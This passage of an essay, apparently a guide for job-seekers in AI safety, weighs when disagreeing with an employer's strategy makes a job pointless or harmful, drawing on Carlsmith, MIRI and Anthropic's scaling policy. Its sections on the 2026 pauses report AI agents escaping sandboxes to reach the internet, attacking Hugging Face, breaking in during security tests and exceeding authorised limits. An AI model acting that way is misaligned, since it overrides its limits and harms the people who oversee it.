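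Organisations that gave similar answers on divisive beliefs were more likely to collaborate in ten of the 11 countries. The same was true for general beliefs about the problem in ten countries and for beliefs about policy instruments in eight. The evidence favours divisive beliefs, which had the largest estimated effect in five countries, compared with two for each of the other kinds. In Finland, the middle case, one organisation's odds of naming another as a partner were about 2.6 times as high for the pair with the most similar answers on divisive beliefs as for the pair with the least similar, other things being equal. In Japan the ratio was about 15.

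Nearly all the organisations agreed that climate change was happening and that people were helping to cause it, so agreement on those points could hardly explain who worked with whom. Similarly, a candidate for an AI safety job may learn little from finding that her interviewers fear a catastrophe as much as she does. She would learn more by asking them about the questions that divide the field.

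People seem to rely less on shared beliefs when an issue is new. *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems* (Ingold, Fischer and Cairney, 2017) studied fracking policy in Switzerland and the UK while it was still unsettled, and found that people relied more on former contacts than on shared ideology or leadership. *New issues on the agenda*, an unfinished draft by Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023), covers four issues that were new in Switzerland, including fracking, and reports that coordination did not clearly follow shared beliefs. In the dispute over food waste, 15 mostly commercial and economically liberal organisations had similar core beliefs, but only 17% of the possible links among them existed, compared with 20% or 25% of those between them and the remaining organisations, depending on the direction of the link. AI safety is also a young field in which many people know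 each other, so some working relationships may be based more on acquaintance than on agreement, and could weaken as people's positions become firmer.

This research has limits as a guide to choosing a job. It is about allies, who can coordinate loosely and stay in their own organisations, whereas an employee takes instructions. *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy* points out that collaborators may share beliefs because they sought out like-minded partners or because they grew more alike while working together. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the advocacy coalition framework from 2007 to 2014 alone, but Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, considers the framework largely descriptive and finds little empirical confirmation of its hypotheses.

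### A test for one job

The framework is about which disagreements keep people from cooperating. A job-seeker also needs to know which disagreements would make the work itself a mistake. To find out, they can ask whether the job would still be worth doing if they were right and the organisation were wrong.

A disagreement with an organisation's strategy is partial if the job would still be worth doing supposing the candidate is right. It is foundational if the job would then have no point or would do harm. These are working definitions, since the field has no standard ones. In ordinary speech, people who call a disagreement fundamental sometimes mean only that they feel strongly about it.

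"Worth doing" means better than leaving the work undone. People often turn down worthwhile jobs because they could do more good elsewhere, but that is a separate question. The work must also be permissible in the candidate's view. Sabatier distinguishes moral reasoning based on rules from moral reasoning based on consequences. Someone who believes that nobody should help a company build superintelligence, however much good the particular job would do, has a foundational disagreement.

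Whether a disagreement is partial or foundational depends on the job as much as on the belief. A security engineer who thinks her company should never have built its models has a partial disagreement, because if she is right that they are dangerous, keeping them from thieves is still useful. A spokesperson who shares her opinion has a foundational disagreement, because her job is to persuade journalists and officials that the company's work is good for the world, and if she is right, she does harm whenever she succeeds. Unlike the engineer, she also has to say things she thinks are false.

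A disagreement can be foundational even if it is only about degree. For example, a nonprofit might train students who should reach influential posts in about ten years. It expects very capable AI in 15 years, but one of its teachers expects it in four. They agree about what AI will do, how dangerous it is and who should govern it. Yet if the teacher is right, nearly all his students will reach those posts too late, and his job has lost most of its purpose.

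Differences of degree can also turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose a company thinks that its influence on its rivals lowers the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points and that its contribution to the race raises it by one, for a net reduction of two points. An employee agrees that both effects exist, but thinks the influence lowers the chance by one point and the contribution to the race raises it by three, for a net increase of two. If her job is to make the company more successful in general, her work is harmful by her own estimate.

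By contrast, even a deep disagreement about values can be partial. A tester at METR may care only about people alive today, while her colleagues care mainly about the long-term future of humanity. They all want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and testing for this is still useful if her values are correct. The disagreement would matter more if she had to decide which risks METR should test for first, because she and her colleagues might choose differently.

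The test classifies a disagreement and doesn't decide whether to take the job, because the employee may not be sure that she is right. Suppose a job would do 10 units of good if the company is right and 30 units of harm if she is. The disagreement is foundational, but if $p$ is the probability that she is right, the job's expected value is

$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p,$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below 25%. Someone with only a mild suspicion that the company's plan is disastrous could therefore reasonably take this job. She would have to be honest about how mild the suspicion was.

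### Distrust and dislike of a decision

Candidates can easily confuse disagreement with a strategy and distrust of the people who run it. A candidate may fully endorse a company's promise to stop if its tests reveal serious danger, yet doubt that its leaders would keep the promise. She needs to ask whether the job would still be worth doing if they broke it. It could be for a security engineer, but probably not for someone whose only task was to supply the warning that should trigger the stop. For that person, the distrust is as serious as a foundational disagreement.

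Sabatier also argues that even opponents whose dispute is mainly factual reach an agreement only if they come to trust each other to listen, look for compromises and keep promises. He adds that this trust is between particular people, so turnover among the negotiators destroys it. Similarly, if an employee's confidence in a company rests on one cautious executive, it may no longer be justified when that executive leaves.

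Disagreement itself produces distrust. Sabatier describes a "devil shift", in which people come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. This happens partly because people filter new information through their existing beliefs and remember defeats better than victories. Someone who has spent years arguing against a frontier company should check whether her distrust comes from something the company did or only from the argument.

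Distrust prevents joint work more often than it prevents contact. Karimo and colleagues describe a study of American fracking policy by Lee and Dodge (2019), in which most organisations stayed in touch with some they distrusted, for instance to monitor them or to change their minds. Only public agencies and legal organisations reported collaborating with organisations they distrusted, and they did so to remain neutral. So a person who distrusts a company's leaders may do better as an outside evaluator or a critic with good contacts than as an employee.

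A single bad decision is evidence about an organisation's strategy if the organisation would make it again for the same reasons. Otherwise it may be just a mistake. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thought it was bad that the company had once used secret agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it. Anthropic had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones, so his complaint was about past conduct. He also mentioned some evidence that early investors had understood Anthropic to be committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. If Anthropic had broken such a commitment, he wrote, that would be a reason to doubt its other safety promises. But he noted that Anthropic had taken costly steps to hold back in the past. That suggested to him that its reluctance had been sincere and that it had later changed course, which he distinguished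 from breaking a promise.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. Anthropic hired him to help design the character of its model Claude, including the written specification of how Claude should behave. Before he started, he published a long account of his disagreements with the company, speaking only for himself.

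His goals were fairly close to Anthropic's. He felt better about its attitude to safety and its fit with his values than about those of some competitors. He shared Anthropic's concern about governments or others using AI to impose authoritarian rule, but expected to give more weight to misalignment.

His beliefs about the world differed more. He considered himself substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee or leader. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause or help to cause this.

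His most severe criticism was that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought the best available plan was to hope that alignment would, by luck, not need rapid scientific progress, or that weaker AI systems could do the research. People would find those systems' work harder and harder to check, and could not safely learn from critical failures. He thought that medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk at the current level of understanding, and that the only viable justification for trying was that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to try.

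He thought he might have pushed harder than Anthropic for some forms of regulation and spoken more openly about loss of control, but he was less certain about these tactical disagreements. A warning about misalignment from a leading company is unusually credible, and he thought Anthropic should choose carefully when to give one.

He joined all the same, because he thought it might be his best way to help. Models that become more capable than people will raise hard philosophical questions about how they ought to behave, and his background suited him to working on those questions. He had also been writing about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see what putting alignment plans into practice was like. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and he did not think his decision depended on it. He wanted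 a worldwide, enforceable halt to developing superintelligence until people understood how to build it safely. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some competitors seemed determined to continue whatever anyone else did.

Even if Carlsmith is right wherever he and Anthropic differ, companies are still building these systems, and Claude will still behave in one way or another. Designing its character well is therefore still useful, so by his own account the disagreement is partial rather than foundational, even though it concerns whether humanity survives.

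A critic could reply that good character also makes Claude a better product, which strengthens a company that Carlsmith thinks may help to end the world. This objection would be decisive if he thought Anthropic's success did more harm than his own work did good. He doesn't, but his answer depends heavily on estimates that other people dispute.

The weakest point in Carlsmith's case is a doubt about the job itself. Most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their specification, in which case it hardly matters how well the specification is written. Carlsmith describes two versions of this argument. In the first, it is easy to write instructions that forbid a takeover but hard to build a model that follows them. In the second, writing the instructions is hard too, but developers are on course to fail earlier, at getting models to obey instructions at all. He finds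 the first version more convincing, gives both some weight, and thinks the work is worth trying anyway. Someone who agrees with every part of Anthropic's strategy could have the same doubt, so a candidate should ask whether the job is worth doing both if she is right about the strategy and if she is wrong.

Carlsmith's disagreements would be harder to live with in other jobs at the same company. Someone with his views who trained larger models would be helping to build what Carlsmith thinks nobody should build yet, and could defend the work only by pointing to what competitors would do. A lobbyist with his views would have a foundational disagreement if the company asked him to argue against regulation he thought necessary. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. He also wrote that he would leave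 if he came to think joining had been a mistake, though he thought the most likely reason for leaving was that he could do better work elsewhere.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Sometimes an organisation's views change while an employee's stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to research alignment. When MIRI (2024) announced a new strategy, one reader pointed out that it might have hired many of its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and wondered whether these staff could switch to policy and public outreach.

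MIRI's goal had stayed the same, but its beliefs had changed. In its newsletter, MIRI explained that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It changed its theory of change accordingly and made broad public communication and policy change its top priority. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that the objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

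MIRI continued to do research. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy. A member of its communications staff, replying to a post by Roko on the EA Forum, said that its researchers now included a Technical Governance Team. Technical governance deals with technical questions raised by laws and treaties, such as how one country could check that another was not secretly training a forbidden model. Some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

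A MIRI researcher might still have thought in 2024 that alignment was solvable in time. If she was right, her alignment research was worth more than MIRI believed, so by the test her disagreement was partial. Her problem would have been practical, because MIRI was moving people and attention away from the work she thought most important.

In a communications job, the same researcher's disagreement would have been foundational. She would have been telling the public that only a worldwide shutdown could save humanity, while believing that researchers could solve the problem. Technical governance might have suited her better. A way to check compliance with a shutdown agreement would help give alignment researchers more time if they needed it, and could still be useful for enforcing milder rules if they did not.

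A colleague who agreed with MIRI's pessimism could have been worse off in a research post. If she believed, as MIRI did, that nobody was going to solve alignment in time, she might have concluded that her own alignment research probably had little point. Agreeing with an organisation's strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular job there is worth doing. People can easily miss this when the strategy has just changed and the old jobs still exist.

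### Two invented cases

A woman who supports a global pause on frontier AI gets an offer to run a coding product at a frontier company. She likes the team and would be good at the job. If she is right that the world needs to slow down, a successful product would do harm by bringing in money for larger models and attracting investors to the whole industry. The disagreement is therefore foundational. The harm from one product manager may be small, but the test is whether the job would do harm, not how much.

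She might say that she wants a pause only if everyone joins in, and that one company's restraint would achieve nothing. Carlsmith holds a view like this. It is a reason not to demand that the company close by itself, but to justify helping it grow she would need a further belief, for example that a richer and more respected company would use its position to bring about a pause. If she believes that, she agrees with much of the company's theory of change, and she should ask herself whether she believed it before the offer arrived. Her support for a pause would not be an obstacle if the same company offered her a job designing ways to verify one.

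The other case is a policy analyst at a think tank. His colleagues expect AI systems to be able to do most research within three years, while he expects this to take 15. His job is to draft rules that would require companies to report serious accidents. His disagreement is partial because, even if he is right, governments will still need the rules, only later than the think tank believes, and an early law may be easier to correct. He would probably spend more time improving the draft and less time trying to get it through the current session of parliament.

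A different post at the same think tank could make his disagreement foundational. Suppose his job was to persuade ministers to adopt emergency powers this year by arguing that they would not get another chance. If he was right and nothing dramatic happened for ten years, the ministers might ignore the next warning, and they would have powers they didn't need. But if the emergency law expired unless parliament renewed it, a false alarm would do less harm, and his disagreement might be only partial.

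In both cases, knowing that a person "supports a pause" or "expects slow progress" helps very little in judging whether the disagreement is partial or foundational. The analyst's opinion could make one post pointless without affecting another in the same organisation. The product manager will find it harder to find a suitable job at the company, because she objects to its growth and most jobs there contribute to it.

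### How partial disagreements add up

A candidate can apply the test to each of her disagreements, find that every one is partial, and still have a foundational disagreement with the job. This happens when the job's value depends on several things at once.

Consider a tester who looks for dangerous abilities in new models. Her work prevents harm only if four conditions hold: the tests detect the danger, her managers believe the results, the managers then delay the release, and no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Suppose the company gives each condition an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold. Count the harm that a successful test would prevent as 1, and suppose that her work also speeds up the company at a cost of 0.1. If $q_1$ to $q_4$ are the four chances, the value of the job is

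$$V = q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 - 0.1.$$

The tester may think that some of the chances are 50% and not 80%.

| Conditions on which she gives 50% | Chance that all four hold | Value of the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

If the candidate is right about only one of these disagreements, the job is still well worth doing. If she is right about three, it has no value, and if she is right about four, it is harmful. The numbers are invented, but something similar will happen whenever a result depends on a chain of conditions and the work has downsides. The candidate therefore has to ask whether the job would be worth doing if she were right about everything.

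Disagreements can also add up when each one removes a different reason for taking the same job. The tester might expect her results to be useful because managers will act on them, because regulators will read them, or because other companies will copy the tests. If she stops believing that managers will act, she still has the other two reasons. If she also decides that regulators are too weak to act and that other companies won't copy anything expensive, she no longer has any of these reasons to expect her results to be useful.

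Karimo and colleagues cite research on coalitions by Henry, Lubell and McCoy (2011), who found that similar beliefs predicted collaboration, but that the effect seemed to come more from people's belief systems as a whole than from their policy core beliefs. If this also holds for employment, someone who differs from her colleagues on many minor points may find it as hard to work with them as someone who differs on one major point. Karimo and colleagues also mention the possibility that differences drive people apart more strongly than similarities bring them together.

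It also matters whether the disagreements come from the same source. In Field's survey, beliefs about AI tended to come in clusters, so a person who rejects one part of a strategy will often reject several. Suppose the tester is 70% confident of each of her four disagreements. If they are unrelated, the chance that she is right about all of them is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. If they all follow from a single belief, for example that commercial pressure always wins, the chance stays near 70%, and she should take them together much more seriously. It would then make sense to test that belief first.

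Some disagreements don't combine into a larger one, because they affect different things. Most of the disagreements on Carlsmith's long list concern whether anyone should be building superintelligence, and they do little to reduce the value of giving Claude a good character while companies are building it. Other disagreements partly cancel each other out. An analyst who expects slower progress than her think tank does, but also expects parliaments to take much longer to act, may end up with almost the same timetable as her colleagues.

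## Finding out what an organisation will do, and how far to trust one's own view

A candidate who wants to compare her views with an organisation's strategy can read what it publishes and talk to its staff. It is harder to find out what the organisation will do once following its published plan requires sacrifices.

### Stated and acted-on strategy

In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished people's "espoused theory", the account they give of their own behaviour, from their "theory-in-use", which an observer would infer from what they do. An organisation likewise has a stated strategy and the strategy it acts on, which an outsider could infer from its budget, hiring and release dates. The two can differ without anyone lying. Executives may sincerely expect to stop if a test goes badly, then decide to continue when it does because a rival is three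 weeks behind them.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on the alignment of very powerful AI. According to 80,000 Hours, several of the team's senior staff left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly never received the promised share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. An applicant would have learned more by asking a team member how much computing power they had used the month before than by reading the announcement, which told her only what OpenAI intended.

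A company's decision is evidence that its stated strategy is sincere only to the extent that sincerity would make the decision more likely. Almost any company can publish a page about safety, whether it means it or not. An action that requires sacrifice is better evidence because an insincere company would be less likely to take it. But even a large expense may reveal little about sincerity. A data centre costs billions, and both a careful company that wanted to stay at the frontier and a reckless one would build it.

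80,000 Hours advises candidates to look for credible signs of a company's plans, such as large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments, and not to rely on what the company or its staff say. It warns that managers and colleagues will be keen to explain how much good the work does. Most will be honest, but they are selected for their belief in the company's decisions, since people who doubted the company mostly turned the job down or left. Agreement among ten enthusiastic interviewers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people.

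### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in the first version of its responsible scaling policy, committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

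Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against less careful companies.

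Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had concluded that full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

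Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He thought that promising to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea. Under the old policy, he had felt strong pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because concluding otherwise would have required the company to stop. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

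This change is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't intend to stop alone just because their safeguards fall short of what they would recommend to everyone. Karnofsky says he doesn't expect any frontier company to pause for long on its own because of such a policy. The change doesn't show that Anthropic will never slow down. It also suggests that Anthropic is being candid, since a company that planned to break the promise could have left it in place until it had to act on it.

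The change also shows that a match at hiring may not last. Someone who joined in 2024 because of the pledge no longer had it two years later. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, all within five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" propose changes and the board approves them. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so an outsider who has accepted an offer might get no warning. If her acceptance depends on one commitment, she should decide beforehand what she would do if the company dropped it.

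### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own work during 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra |
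| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models during security tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

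The pauses show that a frontier company can stop some of its work for weeks, which counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible. But three of the five followed incidents in which the companies' own models had gone where they shouldn't have. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would probably have stopped too, so these three are weak evidence of what either company would do if a test gave a worrying result before anything had gone wrong.

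OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a continuing expense. By OpenAI's own estimate, its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This may be better evidence than a two-week stop, because the company has to keep paying after the news coverage ends.

OpenAI used its September pause to fix the security flaws it had found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that teams of agents, set to attack its defences, found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within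 its authorised limits in internal tests. If so, OpenAI held back a product because of its own tests, though it may also have had a commercial reason, since a model that ignores its limits is a poor product.

Anthropic's April freeze came before its models' break-ins became public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found problems in more than 10% of the training tasks it was using. In a separate effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. This is good evidence that safety and security can take priority over the product schedule. Still, this work also helps the business, because broken tasks make models worse as well as less safe, and better security protects trade secrets.

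The six-week delay announced in November is harder to dismiss. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a later start to training doesn't necessarily mean a later release. A six-week delay is also little reassurance to someone who thinks the alignment problem needs ten more years.

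Amodei's September call for the whole field to slow down committed Anthropic to little beyond the promised access for outside evaluators. In August Anthropic had distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the field, which it said needs coordination between governments and industry. A candidate who wants a coordinated slowdown therefore has some reason to think Anthropic would support one, but Anthropic has been fairly plain that it hasn't promised to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei explains his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and that with many companies able to build it, how they do so matters a great deal.

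### The critics' case against Anthropic

Critics say that Anthropic has repeatedly done things it led people not to expect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Calvin listed several things that concern speed, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy spending on automating AI research. He also listed the end of the pledge to pause and a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In his view, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

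Calvin also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and in its August account it blamed two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter may be the most troubling item on the list, because part of the case for having a careful company at the frontier is that it will tell governments frankly about the dangers it finds.

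Critics have older complaints too. They say Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below, then removed both promises without announcing it. They also accuse it of lobbying to weaken SB 1047, a California safety bill, and of not formally endorsing the bill after getting most of the amendments it wanted. Anthropic argued at the time that nobody yet knew the best practices, so the law should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than prescribe their precautions.

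Amodei answered Calvin with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for the later California law SB 53, its very strict filters against biological misuse, its delay of a model called Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and a contribution of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund. He pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi accepts that these actions were costly, but thinks the company had to take several of them for other reasons. On the scaling policy, Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and that people should judge each revision on its merits without assuming that loosening a promise is dishonourable.

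The items about speed are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down together, and wanted to stay ahead until they did, would buy chips just as a reckless one would. The loosened promises are stronger evidence, because people expected them to hold when they became inconvenient. The two lists suggest a company that spends substantial money on safeguards its leaders think worthwhile, but avoids rules that would stop them from making the largest decisions themselves. If that is right, a candidate who joins is mostly trusting the leaders' judgement.

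Criticism continued after that exchange. In November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item relaying the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy ahead of its stock market listing. The campaign group Future of Life Institute accused it of racing towards AI that can build itself. If the report is accurate, the weakened policy still has some practical effect, but the item is thin evidence of how much.

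### What to check before accepting

**Public commitments.** A candidate can list a company's dated promises and look up what happened to each. She should compare the old and new texts herself, because a company's summary of its changes may leave out the ones she cares about. Anthropic publishes its earlier policies, in several cases with the changes marked. It has kept some of its promises. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters almost three months early. Anthropic chose that goal and judged its own success, so meeting it is weaker evidence that the company keeps its word than keeping a promise that required it to halt a product.

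**Who can overrule whom.** Formal power can fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, he regained control and the board was replaced. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve in advance only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems impose similar risks anyway. Critics say that, because Anthropic's agreement with its investors is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss the chief executive. Applicants could ask whether anyone has ever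 blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted.

Former employees have seen how decisions were made and no longer depend on the company for a salary, though they may still own shares. But unhappy people are more likely to leave, as some did publicly in 2026, so it is worth talking to at least one person who left for an unrelated reason, such as moving to another city. Former employees' silence is hard to interpret, because they may have agreed to it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising it or mentioning the agreement. Anthropic's current policy rules out clauses that would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns.

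**Questions after an offer.** Once a company has made an offer, it has a reason to answer awkward questions. For example:

- When did a safety concern last delay a release, for how long, and who decided?
- What test result would make the company stop training its next model?
- How much computing power did this team ask for last quarter, and how much did it get?
- What happened to the last person here who opposed a launch?
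- Has the company moved anyone hired for this job to other work?

An answer that includes a date is more useful than a description of the culture. The last question matters because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that, during hiring, encourage applicants for safety roles to try for different ones. A candidate can also ask for changes, such as a published safety plan or better protection for whistleblowers. An anonymous AI lab employee reports seeing people win concessions this way. Candidates who decline an offer can tell the recruiter why, since recruiters have to explain failures to their managers.

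A trial period, such as a short contract or an internship, shows whether safety staff get the resources they need and whether managers read their results. It is less useful for predicting whether the company would give up a profitable release, because such decisions are rare and temporary staff seldom see them. A candidate who can't get a trial can treat the first six months of the job as one. Candidates should write down before starting what would make them leave, since their views may change once they are there.

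The same checks apply outside the frontier companies. An evaluation group needs the companies' cooperation, so a candidate can look for cases where it published something those companies would have preferred to keep private. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified its fixes. That is better evidence of their independence than a statement on a website. A candidate for a think tank job could ask whether the think tank has ever published a conclusion its main funder disliked.

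### When other people's disagreement should change your mind

Even after researching a company, a candidate may still disagree with intelligent people there who know more than she does. They have used unreleased models and watched decisions being made. But they are also selected for their belief in the company and paid by it, often partly in shares. Outside critics are freer to say what they think but have less information, and many have friendships and reputations that would suffer if they changed their minds.

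Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", people with roughly the same evidence and the same ability to assess it. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. They have been equally reliable in the past, but when they work out each person's share in their heads, one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

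In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga proposes that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had beforehand that you would be the one who was right if the two of you disagreed. That is 50% with a peer, lower with someone better informed, and higher with someone less reliable.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2010) objects that this gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose one person has read the evidence correctly and the other has misread it. If both have to adopt a view halfway between their own, it makes no difference that one reasoned well. Kelly thinks the disagreement and the original evidence both count, so the better reasoner may stay closer to her first opinion. This is hard to apply because both people usually believe they are the better reasoner.

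Christensen argues that you should judge the other person's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning. A candidate can't dismiss an Anthropic researcher just because she thinks he is wrong about Anthropic, since that is the point in dispute. She can give his opinion less weight because he owns shares in the company, or more because he correctly predicted its last three decisions. She should judge her own reliability the same way, particularly if she has just received a large offer or if all her friends campaign against the company.

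Elga allows people to hold on to their own views more firmly in messy disputes, such as the one over abortion, where people who disagree about the main question also disagree about many related ones. You may never have regarded your opponent as a peer on the subject, so you needn't move halfway towards their view. Since beliefs about AI also come in clusters, this could let a candidate dismiss nearly everyone who disagrees with her. It is safer to look for narrower questions on which both sides have a record, such as whether the company has delayed products before.

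Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would delay a profitable model if tests showed it was dangerous. An insider tells her that it would. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{he says this} \mid \text{it would delay})}{P(\text{he says this} \mid \text{it would not})}.$$

If insiders are right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, the fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4. But if doubters seldom stay at the company, insiders might say "it would delay" 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false, which makes the fraction 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

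| What she hears | Fraction | New chance that the company would delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unbiased insider says it would | 4 | 63% |
| A selected insider says it would | 1.5 | 39% |
| A selected insider says it would not | 0.25 | 10% |

The first row matches Elga's rule. She expected to be right 70% of the time and the insider 80%, so if they disagree and their errors are independent, the chance that she is right is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. The other rows show that she should give much more weight to a doubter inside the company than to an enthusiast. A second enthusiast usually adds less than the first, because he went through the same selection and heard the same arguments.

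How much to defer also depends on the question. Insiders know best what an unreleased model can do and how carefully the company tests it. They have less of an advantage in judging whether the world would be better off without their employer, and on that question their interests are most likely to bias them. Someone who has spent years in government may be a better judge of whether a law could slow the race. If the dispute is about how much risk to accept to cure diseases sooner, better information about the models won't settle it.

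Before she spends weeks deciding whom to believe, she can check whether the answer would change her decision. Suppose the job does harm if the company wouldn't delay, and the stakes are 10 units of good against 30 of harm, as in the earlier example, so she should refuse the job if the chance of harm is above 25%. The chance is 61% after she hears from the selected insider and 37% after she hears from the unbiased one, so she should refuse either way. If the possible harm were only 10 units, the limit would be 50%, and her decision would depend on how far she trusted the insider.

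## Whether a job can do good in an organisation that does harm

Suppose a candidate has checked a frontier company's record, listened to people on both sides, and still thinks the company makes a catastrophe more likely. It has offered her a job on its safety team. There is a short argument for turning it down:

- The company does more harm than good.
- Anyone who works for an organisation strengthens whatever it does.
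- Nobody should add to an organisation's harm.

If all three claims are true, she should refuse, and so should the company's accountants and cooks. People who share her fears about AI dispute each of the claims.

### The case against safety research at AI companies

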